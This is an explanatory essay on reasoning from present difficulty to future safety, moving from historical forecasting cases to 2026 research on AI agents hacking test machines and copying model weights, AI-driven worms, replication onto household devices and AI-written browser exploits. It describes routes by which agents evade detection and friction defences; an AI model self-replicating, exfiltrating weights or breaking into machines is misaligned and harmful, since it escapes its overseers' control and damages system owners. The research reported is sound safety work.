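# Arguments from present friction in debates about future AI risk

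## The argument and the premise it leaves out

An argument from present friction is an inference from "this is hard to do now" to "this will not be a danger later". People have made such arguments about aircraft and atomic energy, and now make them about artificial intelligence. In a typical exchange, one person worries that an AI system might some day copy itself onto computers its owners do not control. Another replies that the files run to a hundred gigabytes or more, that moving so much data is slow and conspicuous, and that there is nothing to worry about. The second speaker may well be right about this year, but the first was worried about some later year.

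A trained AI model is made up of numbers called weights, which are stored in files. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. Some developers keep their weights on their own servers, while others release models with open weights, which anyone can download. A model by itself only turns an input into an output, typically text into more text. An agent is a model that can also act by running programs, looking at the results, keeping notes and continuing through many steps. The software around the model that lets it do this is called an agent scaffold. Disputes about future risk are often about how difficult a particular step would be for an agent, or for a person who has one.

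### The steps of the argument

Written out, the reassurance has three lines:

1. The harm needs step S.
2. Step S is hard today.
3. So the harm will not come.

Lines 1 and 2 support the conclusion that the harm is unlikely today, as long as S is hard enough to deter everyone who would want to do it. Line 3 is the first line about the future, so to reach it the speaker also needs to assume that the obstacle will still be there, with no way round it, at the date in question. This is the persistence premise, and people who use the argument usually leave it out.

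A little notation makes the gap easier to see. Call the date T. If the harm cannot happen without S, then

P(harm by T) ≤ P(someone manages S by T).

That inequality is sound and gives the argument its force. But the speaker needs the right-hand side to be small at T, and has offered evidence about its size now. If another route, R, avoids S, the upper bound rises to P(S by T) + P(R by T), and evidence about S doesn't bear on the second term. The persistence premise can therefore fail either because the obstacle becomes easier to overcome or because it stops mattering, even if it stays just as hard.

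The premise that present friction will persist is often true. It nearly always holds for the next month, so someone who says "that's too hard" about a question on that timescale doesn't need to defend it. Over ten years the premise does need a defence, but it rarely gets one because listeners assume it without noticing.

How good the defence can be depends on the kind of obstacle. Friction makes an action slow, expensive or tedious, but still possible. The patience, labour or money needed to overcome it can change, and people differ in how much they will put in. A hard barrier is one that more patience, labour or money does not overcome, so it is much easier to argue that it will persist. For example, if no network path joins two computers, a program on one cannot get a file to the other, however long it tries. The same obstacle can be a hard barrier for one actor or method and friction for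 another, though. A person with a cable could easily connect the two computers.

### Yudkowsky's essay

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) attacked this reasoning. It responded to people who wanted to put off work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend) until artificial general intelligence (AGI) looked closer. AGI loosely means a system that can do any mental work a person can. The title draws on a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students on their own responded 75% of the time, but five of eight groups of three did not react or report the smoke. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm matters less as evidence of fire than as a way to let people act without looking foolish, and that there would be signs of AGI approaching but no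 equivalent of the alarm.

The fourth of his several reasons, "The future uses different tools", concerns friction. As he read them, heads of AI laboratories who wrote popular articles at the time had three grounds for placing AGI decades away. They did not know how to build it with present technology. They knew from experience how hard the existing work was, with long hours spent adjusting settings to get anything to run at all. They also dealt daily with systems that still lacked common sense. The second ground is an argument from present friction. He answered it by asking how many years pass before one computer science graduate can do in a week anything that the whole research community could once do with neural networks, given any amount of effort.

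The most common answer he got was five. By 2017 a student had better processors, ready-made software libraries and a handful of training techniques that made routine what had been a struggle in 2012. He concluded that anything machine learning researchers can do at all is probably at most a few years from being easy. The evidence is thin, because he collected replies on Twitter from people whose credentials he did not know and checked them against his own impression. It is also narrower than the slogan, since it concerns feats that somebody had already managed once. It is highly relevant to a step that people now perform slowly and by hand. He offered less about steps nobody has ever performed, mainly the remark that researchers in 2017 could do some things with great effort that had been out of reach in 2012.

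In his fourth point, Yudkowsky also argued that experts who say AGI is decades off are reporting how long the job feels as though it would take with current tools and knowledge. That feeling cannot change as the goal approaches, because laboratories do not pay people well to do what a student can do in a week, and whatever becomes easy stops being part of the job. People at the frontier will therefore find the work as hard in the last year as in the first, so their difficulty is little evidence of when AGI will arrive.

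That selection effect seems right, and it needs no historical support. The claim about how experts reason is more of a guess. He inferred it because he found no attempt, in the articles he had read, to forecast the tools that would exist in five years. His only other evidence was an anecdote from a conference where a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. Between them, they named a robot that unloads a dishwasher without breaking anything and a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test in which a program must work out what a pronoun refers to. The best result at the time was 50 to 60%. Within months a paper reported about 70%, which didn't refute the prediction but made it less secure. One panel is weak evidence,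 but the question is a good one because answering it requires naming an obstacle and a date, and the persistence premise is about both.

### The historical cases

Yudkowsky leaned on history as well, and his examples have since become standard. They hold up unevenly.

In 1901, the Wright brothers tested a new glider at Kill Devil Hills, North Carolina, and it produced much less lift than their formula predicted. They suspected either the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal's measurements or a standard coefficient in the formula. *Not within a Thousand Years*, a history of the glider on a Mississippi State University website, reproduces Wilbur's later account. After considering the money spent and the distance still to go, the brothers judged their experiments a failure and doubted they would resume them. At the time, Wilbur predicted "that men would sometime fly, but that it would not be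 within our lifetime". The brothers flew under power in 1903. In a 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France, Wilbur said he had predicted fifty years, which is the version Yudkowsky used, and Orville eventually remembered the figure as a thousand.

Michael Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting*, pointed out that all of this comes from the inventors' own recollections. Wilbur may have improved the story, misremembered it, or just been venting frustration in 1901. His two versions agree in substance, since for a man of 34 fifty years is about the rest of his life, so he probably said something of the kind. But it was a private remark at the end of a bad summer, so it is a poor example of expert forecasting. It is a very good example of someone predicting a date from how the work feels, and the obstacle behind that feeling was partly a wrong number in a formula.

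On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that hopes of getting power from atoms were "moonshine". Reports differ on exactly what he called moonshine. In the London *Times* report, as quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), he dismissed anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms. The report in *Nature*, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), called such expectations "the merest moonshine", and a cable in the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) was just as sweeping. But *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of how people received the discovery of fission, quotes him as applying the word only to the claim that we can use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". Invention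 & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* gives the same limiting words and adds that Rabi, Bohr, Millikan and Einstein agreed with him.

With the limiting words, Rutherford's statement was true of 1933, but without them it was a false claim about the future that relied on the persistence premise. It is hard to be sure which version he said, but Badash and colleagues think he did expect the nucleus to keep absorbing more energy than it gave back. The historian John Jenkin, whose paper Backreaction summarises, has another explanation, that Rutherford foresaw a terrible weapon and deliberately played down the prospect. If so, he made no forecasting error, though he gave the public the same bad reassurance.

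Rutherford's reasoning about the method was sound. In his laboratory, Cockcroft and Walton had split lithium by firing protons at it. Each hit released a great deal of energy, but hardly any of the protons hit, and accelerating them all took far more energy than the hits released. Running the machine for longer would not have helped, so this was close to a hard barrier for that method. It did not rule out getting energy from the nucleus by other means. The year before the moonshine speech, James Chadwick, in the same laboratory, had identified the neutron, which nuclei do not repel because it has no electric charge. The *Nature* report of the speech even predicted that the neutron would prove a powerful tool of research. Leo Szilard conceived of a neutron chain reaction in the same month as the speech, by most accounts because it had annoyed him.

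Yudkowsky was not quite fair in comparing Rutherford to an engineer who resents being told that the work is easy. According to Badash and colleagues, Rutherford said "moonshine" partly out of irritation, but the reason he gave was an energy balance. He was wrong about the other half of the premise, whether there were ways around the problem. Yudkowsky also described him as ruling out net energy from fission, which nobody discovered until the end of 1938.

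Enrico Fermi made his estimate in early 1939, just after physicists in America heard about fission. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the companion site to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, retells the conversation. The physicist Isidor Rabi told Fermi that Szilard feared a chain reaction might be possible, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" When asked what he meant, Fermi said there was a remote possibility, and when Rabi pressed him for a number, he said ten percent. Rabi objected that ten percent is not remote if one may die of it. The 2017 essay restates Fermi's estimate as 90% confidence that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, which is the same probability without the tone of the original remark. Yudkowsky also believed that Fermi had later said net power from fission was fifty years away, but he admitted that he had lost the citation, so that remark is best left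 aside. Fermi went on to direct the first self-sustaining chain reaction, which ran in Chicago. Herbert Anderson, who was on the team, gives the date as 2 December 1942.

Aird suggested that Fermi may not have been wrong in any useful sense, since things with a ten percent chance happen one time in ten. A commenter replied that if Fermi still thought a chain reaction unlikely four years before building one, whatever his exact number, then most of the information he needed was not yet available to him. Both points seem fair. But the case has little bearing on the argument from friction, because nobody had said the job was too laborious. Fermi had already raised the possibility of a chain reaction himself at a private meeting in Washington. He doubted whether splitting uranium releases spare neutrons, a question about nature that Szilard and Walter Zinn settled in a single afternoon, on 3 March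 1939.

Szilard, the chain reaction's most committed supporter, is a better example from the same history. He had believed in the idea since 1933 and had tried several elements without success. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty asking it to withdraw his patent because he could not make the process work. A few weeks after giving up on the idea, he heard about fission.

Niels Bohr comes closest to a pure argument from friction. Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238, and a bomb needs the rare uranium-235. Chemical methods cannot separate the two, so engineers have to exploit a tiny difference in weight. The Nuclear Museum's *Enriching Uranium* describes one way to do this, which is to push a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers that the lighter molecules cross slightly more readily. In *A negative influence by Bohr and working in secret*, a 1996 interview,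 Teller remembered Bohr telling a group of physicists that it could not be done "unless you wanted to turn the whole country into a factory". Teller was recalling this more than half a century later and may have the place or the date wrong.

Bohr's remark was a good estimate of the resources required. According to an oral history at the Nuclear Museum, the Manhattan Project held about 60,000 acres in Tennessee, mainly for separating isotopes, and 500,000 in Washington State for reactors. Bohr concluded that it "cannot be done" by assuming that nobody would commit such resources, but within a few years a government at war did. The project also avoided the work he had estimated by using the Washington reactors to make plutonium, which also works in a bomb and which chemists can extract without separating uranium isotopes.

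In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Arthur C. Clarke divided failed predictions into failures of imagination, where the decisive facts are still unknown and the forecaster does not allow for them, and failures of nerve, where the forecaster has the relevant facts but will not accept where they lead. Bohr's prediction looks like a failure of nerve, since he had the physics and knew roughly what the project would require. Clarke rightly classed Rutherford's as a failure of imagination. The scheme's weakness is that one can apply it only afterwards, because in 1939 a failure of nerve would have sounded the same as a sober judgement about what the project would require.

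### Picked cases and weak evidence

The obvious weakness of this list is that it includes only technologies that were eventually built. Aird argued that someone looking for experts who wrongly dismissed an invention could probably find four, whether experts in general are right 99% of the time or 1% of the time. The cases show that such errors happen, but not how often.

Atomic energy also supplies counterexamples. Badash and colleagues collected the hopes that followed the discovery of radioactivity in 1896. In 1900 the chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered whether discs of radium would soon light bicycles. Newspapers reported that an ounce of radium held enough energy to drive a car round the world. None of these hopes came true, and for more than thirty years anybody who said that atomic power was a long way off was correct. Technologies that people rightly called distant do not make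 good anecdotes, so lists like the one above leave them out.

Yudkowsky anticipated this and granted that some of the people who said flight was decades away were right at the time. He claimed that "I don't see how to do it" feels the same whether the event is fifty years away or two. Szilard's letter to the Admiralty fits that claim well. But if the feeling carries no information, it is not evidence that the event is near either. One commenter on the essay compared the situation to rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. Before every roll, including the last, the right expectation is twenty more rolls. A person in that position will be surprised when the 1 comes up, even if they reasoned well.

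Sarah Constantin, who expected AGI later than Yudkowsky did, raised a different objection in the comments on the essay. Yudkowsky had argued that the timing of a breakthrough depends on the best-informed people in the field, so outsiders should not be reassured when they see nothing coming. Constantin agreed that a hidden laboratory might be far ahead, but she called the point technically true and not probabilistic enough, because absence of evidence is still weak evidence of absence. As a rough test, she read new papers from the main machine learning conferences and found that she was disappointed about as often as she was impressed. She doubted that would happen if secret work were far ahead of published work.

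Suppose, for illustration, that visible signs would appear 60% of the time if a breakthrough were close and 40% of the time if it were far away. Someone who starts at even odds and sees no sign should then put the chance that it is close at 40%, a small shift. The shift would be smaller still where developers work in secret, and larger where the step in question leaves traces that outsiders can count. The weaknesses Constantin listed in the AI systems of 2017 are out of date, but the principle still holds and gives friction arguments modest support. Difficulty today is some evidence of difficulty tomorrow, though far from enough to show that the harm will not come.

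### What a good friction argument would add

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Technology Forecasting*, described the usual mistake as treating a goal like a chain. The critic shows that one link will break and concludes that the goal is out of reach. That reasoning suits an engineer reviewing a particular design but not a forecaster, because a technology fails only if every way of achieving it fails. Vacuum tubes really were going to stop shrinking, but computers kept shrinking because transistors replaced the tubes. Branwen's examples are also successes (the Manhattan and Apollo projects, Edison's filaments), so they are open to Aird's complaint, though the logical point does not depend on them.

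Branwen accepted that the critic is right in two situations: when a law of physics or information theory rules out the goal by any route, and when every route passes through the same difficult step. To illustrate the second, he compared two ways of producing heavily optimised human genomes. Breeding embryos over many generations in the laboratory requires turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again, and there is probably only one workable procedure for that. Building a genome from raw chemicals can use any of several methods, so researchers can switch if one stalls. He therefore bet on building genomes, even though breeding embryos had a head start.

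A friction argument that accounted for all this would include a date, an explanation of what will keep the obstacle in place until then that doesn't rest on how hard the work feels now, and the results of an honest search for other routes to the same harm. If the obstacle is cost, the argument would compare it with what the most determined actor might pay, rather than the average actor. Rutherford could explain what held his obstacle in place but had apparently not looked hard enough for other routes. Bohr knew the cost but misjudged what someone would be willing to pay. It also helps to include a prediction that can be checked sooner, such as the panel's answer to the two-year question.

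Someone offering reassurance can't rule out routes that nobody has thought of, and requiring this would make every reassurance worthless, including the true ones. A reasonable search for routes is enough, though it should be more thorough when the possible harm is worse. Someone giving a warning should likewise describe at least one route by which the obstacle might plausibly be overcome or stop mattering, and give some idea of when.

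## File size as an obstacle to AI systems copying themselves

The exchange about copying and hundred-gigabyte files took place in public, almost word for word, in May 2026. Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, reported that language models could break into test machines and launch working copies of a model on them when researchers told them to. A security specialist replied that a company would notice that much data crossing its network. He was probably right about a well-run company in 2026. It is harder to judge how long he will remain right, because "the files are too big" covers several obstacles, and whether they are shrinking or growing depends on the model.

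### What Palisade tested

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran most of their trials on a single server, using software to create two isolated compartments that behaved like separate machines. One held everything needed to run a model: the weights, the program that loads them and answers queries, and the agent scaffold. The other ran a web application with a planted flaw. The researchers used a single prompt to instruct the agent to break into the second compartment, take control of it and set up the model there. They counted a run as a success only if the new copy answered queries. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested copying without a break-in.

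Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, or 33%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 reached 33%. These rates exclude runs in which a model refused to take part, and some models refused often. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so it succeeded in about 15% of all its runs.

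The agents running on closed models installed copies of a larger open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, instead of copying themselves. Their own weights sit on Anthropic's and OpenAI's servers, where the agents could not reach them, so the researchers supplied the Qwen files. Some press reports got this wrong. Landymore, in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, listed GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 among the models tested and wrote that the successful ones had copied "their" weights. A successful Opus agent actually left behind a running copy of Qwen. The result is evidence of skill at breaking in and installing software, but it does not show that a frontier model could get hold of its own weights or move them to another machine.

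Because of the substitution, every Claude agent had the same 119GB to move. In runs where the agent found the files, Opus 4 transferred them in 8 of 35, Opus 4.5 in 32 of 37, and Opus 4.6 in all 35. Since the file size stayed the same, the improvement came from the agents. Much of the difficulty that seemed in 2025 to come from file size came from having to carry out a long, fiddly task. However, the connection ran inside one server, so these runs don't show how the agents would perform over a slow or monitored connection.

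One further trial did use the internet. Palisade rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first. The model copied its weights to the second machine, the copy there copied them to the third, and the third copied them to the fourth. The three steps took 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help.

### The objections

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist who had no part in the study, raised the problem of file size in comments to the Guardian, which Landymore quotes. He said to "think about how much noise it would make to send 100GB" through a company's network for every machine hacked. Watkins, one of the experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, thought it "not currently feasible" for a model as powerful as Claude Mythos, Anthropic's strongest at the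 time, to replicate, because of the resources it would need.

O'Reilly also objected that the test machines were "soft jelly", with weaknesses that the researchers had put there on purpose. Air and colleagues accept this. Each target had one easy flaw and none of the defensive software that a real company would run, and the prompt told the agent which machine to attack. They suspect that the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would be finding reachable, vulnerable machines with the right hardware, but they did not test this. The 33% and 81% success rates should therefore not be read as rates for real servers. But this objection is about security and would apply equally if the weights took up no space, so it doesn't support the claim about file size.

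Both experts limited their claims to the present. O'Reilly described networks as companies run them now, and Watkins said "currently". *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), which reports experiments in breeding very small models over several generations, likewise says that today's models are too big to spread unnoticed, but that this could change as hardware and algorithms improve. None of these statements includes the persistence premise, so a reader who takes lasting comfort from them has to add it. Rutherford's audience did the same if he really limited "moonshine" to the means then at his disposal.

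One way to test the premise is to ask separately how long the file takes to send, how likely somebody is to notice the transfer, and what hardware the copy needs to run.

### Transfer time

Sending time follows from three quantities. If a model has N parameters, each stored in b bits, and the link carries r bits a second, then

t = N × b / r.

A 100GB file is 800 billion bits, so sending it at 1 gigabit per second, an ordinary speed for office wiring, takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. Developers commonly release weights at 16 bits per parameter. Anyone can round them to 8 or 4 bits, which cuts the file to a half or a quarter of its size but reduces quality somewhat. The table applies the formula to several sizes. The last column gives the number of 80GB graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run large models) needed just to hold the weights in memory.

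| Model | File size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | 80GB GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters, 4 bits | 13.5GB | 1.8 minutes | 1 |
| 27 billion parameters, 16 bits | 54GB | 7.2 minutes | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, as Palisade used it | 119GB | 16 minutes | 2 |
| 1 trillion parameters, 8 bits | 1TB | 2.2 hours | 13 |
| 5 trillion parameters, 8 bits | 5TB | 11 hours | 63 |

These are minimum figures, since real links rarely run at full speed and real files carry some extra data. Even so, transfer time is a very mild form of friction, because a program can wait two hours, or even overnight. Air and colleagues estimate that the whole copying process takes 30 to 60 minutes, and sending 119GB over a gigabit link would take only part of that time. On a link ten times slower, 100GB takes a little over two hours.

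### Detection

O'Reilly's objection was mainly about noise, and it is much stronger here because a defender needs to notice only part of a transfer that the sender has to complete. Air and colleagues agree that a replicating agent leaves visible signs, including large transfers and unusual GPU use, but they list reasons why defenders might miss them or react too late. One reason is that an agent can make a copy within an hour, while the security firm Mandiant puts the median time for a company to detect an intrusion at ten days. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the median covers intrusions of every sort, and one that begins with a 119GB transfer should be easier to catch than most.

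Their point about legitimate traffic is better. The copy could run only on GPU servers, and people who work with those servers move large models around all the time, so the file would have to go where it stands out least. O'Reilly was picturing an ordinary company network, where a 100GB transfer between office computers would look strange, but those computers could not run the copy.

For open weights, the file may not need to cross the network between the two machines. In a smaller share of Palisade's successful runs, the agent worked out, without being prompted, that Qwen was available on a public site and downloaded a copy. The file was the same size, but the suspicious transfer that O'Reilly described did not happen. The persistence premise holds only if there are no such ways around the obstacle, though this one exists only for models whose developers have published the weights.

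So the objection about detection holds well for closed weights and for networks whose owners monitor them, but it is weak for published weights on poorly monitored GPU servers. The Palisade study does not establish how many such servers there are.

### Hardware to run the copy

A copied file does nothing until a machine loads it. According to Air and colleagues, only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs. The alternative is to rent GPUs, which is cheap for the smaller models. The single GPU that Qwen3.6-27B needs costs $1 to $2 an hour, and the pair that the larger Qwen needs costs $5 to $8. Renting enough GPUs for the biggest open models costs far more.

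In a 2026 forum discussion, a sceptic built an argument on that cost. The sceptic wrote that getting Kimi K3, a very large open model, to run on one's own equipment was hard enough to make a person mildly famous online for a few weeks. It was also expensive without economies of scale, and the largest models kept growing. A rogue AI would have to compete for machines with every business and government that wanted them. When someone replied that future models would be cheaper to run, the sceptic answered that this missed the point, because ability matters relative to everyone else's. GPT-3 could have made its owner rich in 2011, but a business built on it now would lose to rivals with better models.

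This argument is stronger than most appeals to friction because it explains why the obstacle should last. Falling prices do not help the rogue system if they help its competitors equally. But the argument assumes that the system must earn money in a market to pay for computing power, which it could instead steal. Some kinds of damage also require only enough ability to break into poorly maintained machines, however good the best models are by then. The system's ability relative to better models still matters where defenders use those models to guard the machines, but that is a separate argument from the cost of hosting.

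Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested whether an AI-driven worm could spread using stolen computing power. A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. The researchers built a prototype around a 2025 open-weight model that fits on one 80GB GPU, and released it in a sealed network of 33 simulated machines. In 15 week-long runs, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 61.8% of the network.

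The worm copied the model only to machines with a GPU. The others, down to small internet-connected devices, received the agent software and sent their queries to a machine that had the model. O'Reilly's picture of 100GB moving to every new victim does not fit this design, and neither does the assumption that every victim must be able to run the model. The design also creates steady traffic between infected machines, which gives defenders another sign to look for.

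The counts warrant the same caution as Palisade's. Every machine in the network had at least one planted weakness, and nobody was defending the network. The researchers also supplied the first GPUs from outside the network, to represent machines the worm had already taken over. They deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, so the experiment does not measure how soon a real company would have detected it.

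### Cheap devices and Anthropic's warning

In October 2026 Anthropic published a warning that goes further, because the replication it describes doesn't need GPU servers. Zhou and Freeman (2026) wrote in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from copying themselves across household devices such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. They expected such a replicator to spread slowly, doubling in number over days, but to be hard to shut down because there would be no central point at which to stop it.

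Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes the main tests, in which researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma 4 across 15 Android television boxes costing about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they ran it. Lack of memory was therefore a hard barrier for one box but only a source of friction for the group, though there was a great deal of it. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, gives the speed as 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. That is about 34,000 tokens a day, which is very little for an agent that has to read, plan and try again.

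In a separate test, a worm had to spread through eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices and get a model working on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models managed individual steps but could not complete the whole sequence. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system project Rocky Linux, objected that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no password. He argued that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not demonstrate what the headline claimed.

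Kurtzer is right about what the experiment demonstrated, and Anthropic's researchers largely agree. Saxton quotes their statement that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" and reports that they call the results an upper bound because the test machines had no passwords. Their headline rests on a forecast that Zhou and Freeman made by extrapolating the past improvement of small models. If that rate continued, models of 30 billion parameters or fewer would match GLM-5.2's performance on these tests by the end of 2026. Matching GLM-5.2 on these tests would not show that small models could get past passwords. But the forecast gives a specific obstacle and a date, so it could soon be publicly proved wrong, unlike most warnings and reassurances on this subject.

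For a trial of a small model, Saxton ran a one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on a cheap home computer and gave it control of three household devices. The model's 768MB file could cross a gigabit link in about six seconds. The model followed its rules and correctly converted "about a third" to 33, but then tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist. One evening with one model proves little, but it illustrates how a model that is small enough to move easily may also be able to do less.

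### Small models and the largest ones

All three parts of the size objection weaken if models of a given ability get smaller, and the Palisade results suggest that this is happening. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of its runs, against 19% for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model from the previous generation with more than four times as many parameters. Each model had fewer than 50 runs and the scaffolds differed, so the gap could be chance, but the smaller model did no worse. It also matched GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released two months before the study appeared, although GPT-5.4 had to install a bigger file.

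Transfer time, detection and hardware are all bigger obstacles for the largest models. Nolan reports that some of the leading models probably have more than 5 trillion parameters. Transfer time is still the smallest problem, since moving 5TB takes only 11 hours. Detection becomes a serious problem, because that transfer is 50 times the size of the one O'Reilly thought absurd. Hardware is a bigger problem still, because a copy of that size needs more than 60 large GPUs working together, and their owners would soon try to find out who was using them.

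The persistence premise is therefore reasonable when applied to the most capable model of the day, which is unlikely to spread unnoticed across ordinary computers for some years if the best models stay huge. It is much less reasonable when applied to all models able to do damage, since some of those may be small enough to spread. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6-27B, the models with publicly downloadable weights that completed these tests, are far from the frontier. The sceptic on the forum would say that such models will always be outclassed, which may well limit the harm they do but does not keep them from spreading.

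An agent can also copy itself without copying a model's weights. The forum post *personality self replicators* points out that agents such as OpenClaw consist of a few text files and an open-source framework, and call a language model that runs elsewhere. Such an agent can copy itself by copying the text files, so file size is not an obstacle. However, the agent depends on whoever runs the model, and a provider that recognises it can cut it off. The post considers these agents unlikely to threaten humanity's existence and compares the harm they might do to that of computer viruses.

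Some developers now deliberately use file size as protection. Anthropic's 2025 security measures, for example, limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. At a hypothetical limit of 10 megabits per second, a 1TB file would take more than nine days to transfer out and a 5TB file about 46. Without such a limit, size protects a model only while files stay large and connections stay slow, and nobody is in charge of either. A developer that sets a limit can lower it as files shrink and investigate when traffic comes close to it. The protection lasts only as long as the developer maintains the limit, and it doesn't cover weights that the developer has already published.

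## Tedious manual work as a defence in computer security

Many defences, such as a limit on outgoing data, make an intrusion so slow that most people capable of it give up or never start, although they do not stop it outright. Other examples are a login page that locks for a minute after three wrong passwords and a network in which an intruder has to break into four machines to reach the fifth. For decades defenders could rely on such measures because few people had the skill to attack a well-maintained system and their time was expensive.

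### The work factor

The standard account of the idea comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 survey of ways to stop people who share a computer from reading or changing one another's files. The survey gives eight principles for designers and adds two from physical security, including the work factor. Under this principle, the designer compares the resources needed to get round a defence with those of a likely attacker. The defence deters the attacker as long as getting round it would take more resources than the attacker is willing to spend.

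This is a quantitative argument from present friction, and it holds only while C stays high. For a password, C can fall greatly. Four lower-case letters allow 26⁴ = 456,976 possible passwords. Someone who types one every ten seconds needs about 53 days to try them all, while a program that tests a million a second needs about half a second.

Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that designers could often calculate the work factor, meaning the effort an attack requires. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* summarises their view. The work factor suits an attacker who guesses passwords by trial and error, but attackers often have "indirect strategies", such as looking for a mistake in the software. Nobody can say in advance how long finding a mistake will take, or whether there is one to find. Saltzer and Schroeder reported that in penetration exercises on many different general-purpose systems,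 users had always managed to write programs that got them unauthorised access. They also warned that concentrating on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat can give false confidence in the system as a whole.

People could only guess how much work it would take to find and exploit a security flaw. Much of that work was skilled and repetitive, and AI models can now do it.

### Firefox flaws in March and April 2026

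In computer security, a vulnerability is a mistake in software that someone could misuse, and an exploit is a program that misuses it. Turning a known vulnerability into an exploit has typically taken a skilled researcher days or weeks.

In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was "currently far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". This was true at the time. The model had found a set of vulnerabilities in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript programs in web pages, but when researchers had it write exploits for them, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. On 7 April, in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported repeating the experiment with a new Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits and got part of the way in 29 more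 cases. Opus 4.6 had needed more than a hundred attempts per working exploit, while Mythos Preview needed only a few if it made a similar number of attempts overall.

The March statement, which Anthropic had qualified with the word "currently", went out of date in about a month. It may already have been a poor guide to what Anthropic's best model could do when it appeared, because Carlini and colleagues describe about a month of testing before their April report. People outside a laboratory can measure friction only with the models they can use, so they may learn late that it has fallen.

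Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview for this work. The researchers attribute the jump to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, so an obstacle of this kind can disappear without anyone trying to remove it. It also disappeared for people who had never been able to do the work themselves. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way to take over a remote machine, left it running overnight, and had a complete exploit in the morning. The company decided against a general release. Under the name Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected firms and open-source developers so that they could start fixing their software.

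In the Firefox test, the researchers ran the exploits against an imitation of one part of the browser. The test left out the sandbox that normally isolates that part from the rest of the computer, as well as Firefox's other layers of protection. The 181 exploits therefore can't be counted as ways to break into a real user's computer.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reports results on two new academic benchmarks that partly close the gap. ExploitGym contains 898 vulnerabilities that developers have since fixed. With two hours for each and the main protections switched off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them in the intended way and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. ExploitBench uses 41 vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and leaves the engine's own sandbox switched on. Mythos Preview took full control of the engine's process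 in 21 cases. Only one other model did so, in two cases, and it needed a proprietary scaffold. ExploitBench doesn't cover the further layers that a complete browser has outside the engine. Anthropic ran the trials of its own models, though the academics behind ExploitBench checked the transcripts.

### Friction defences and hard barriers

Carlini and colleagues concluded that defences which make an attack "tedious, rather than impossible" may become considerably weaker, because models running in large numbers get through tedious steps quickly. Three days later, Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) turned this into advice for companies, recommending controls that hold even against an attacker with unlimited patience and giving examples of defences that do and do not meet that standard.

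| Defence | Anthropic's class | How it works | What patience gains the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra hops | Friction | The intruder must pass through several machines in turn | Each machine is one more routine job |
| Rate limits | Friction | The system accepts only so many requests in a given time | The attempts go in slowly, but they go in |
| Non-standard ports | Friction | A service listens on an unusual port, one of 65,535 numbered channels | A program can try every number |
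| SMS codes | Friction | Logging in requires a code sent by text message | The attacker can keep trying to intercept a code or trick someone into giving one up |
| Hardware-bound credentials | Hard barrier | The secret key stays inside an approved device | Nothing, without the device |
| Expiring tokens | Hard barrier | A digital pass stops working after a short time | Nothing, since a stolen pass is soon useless |
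| Absent network paths | Hard barrier | No connection exists between two machines | Nothing |

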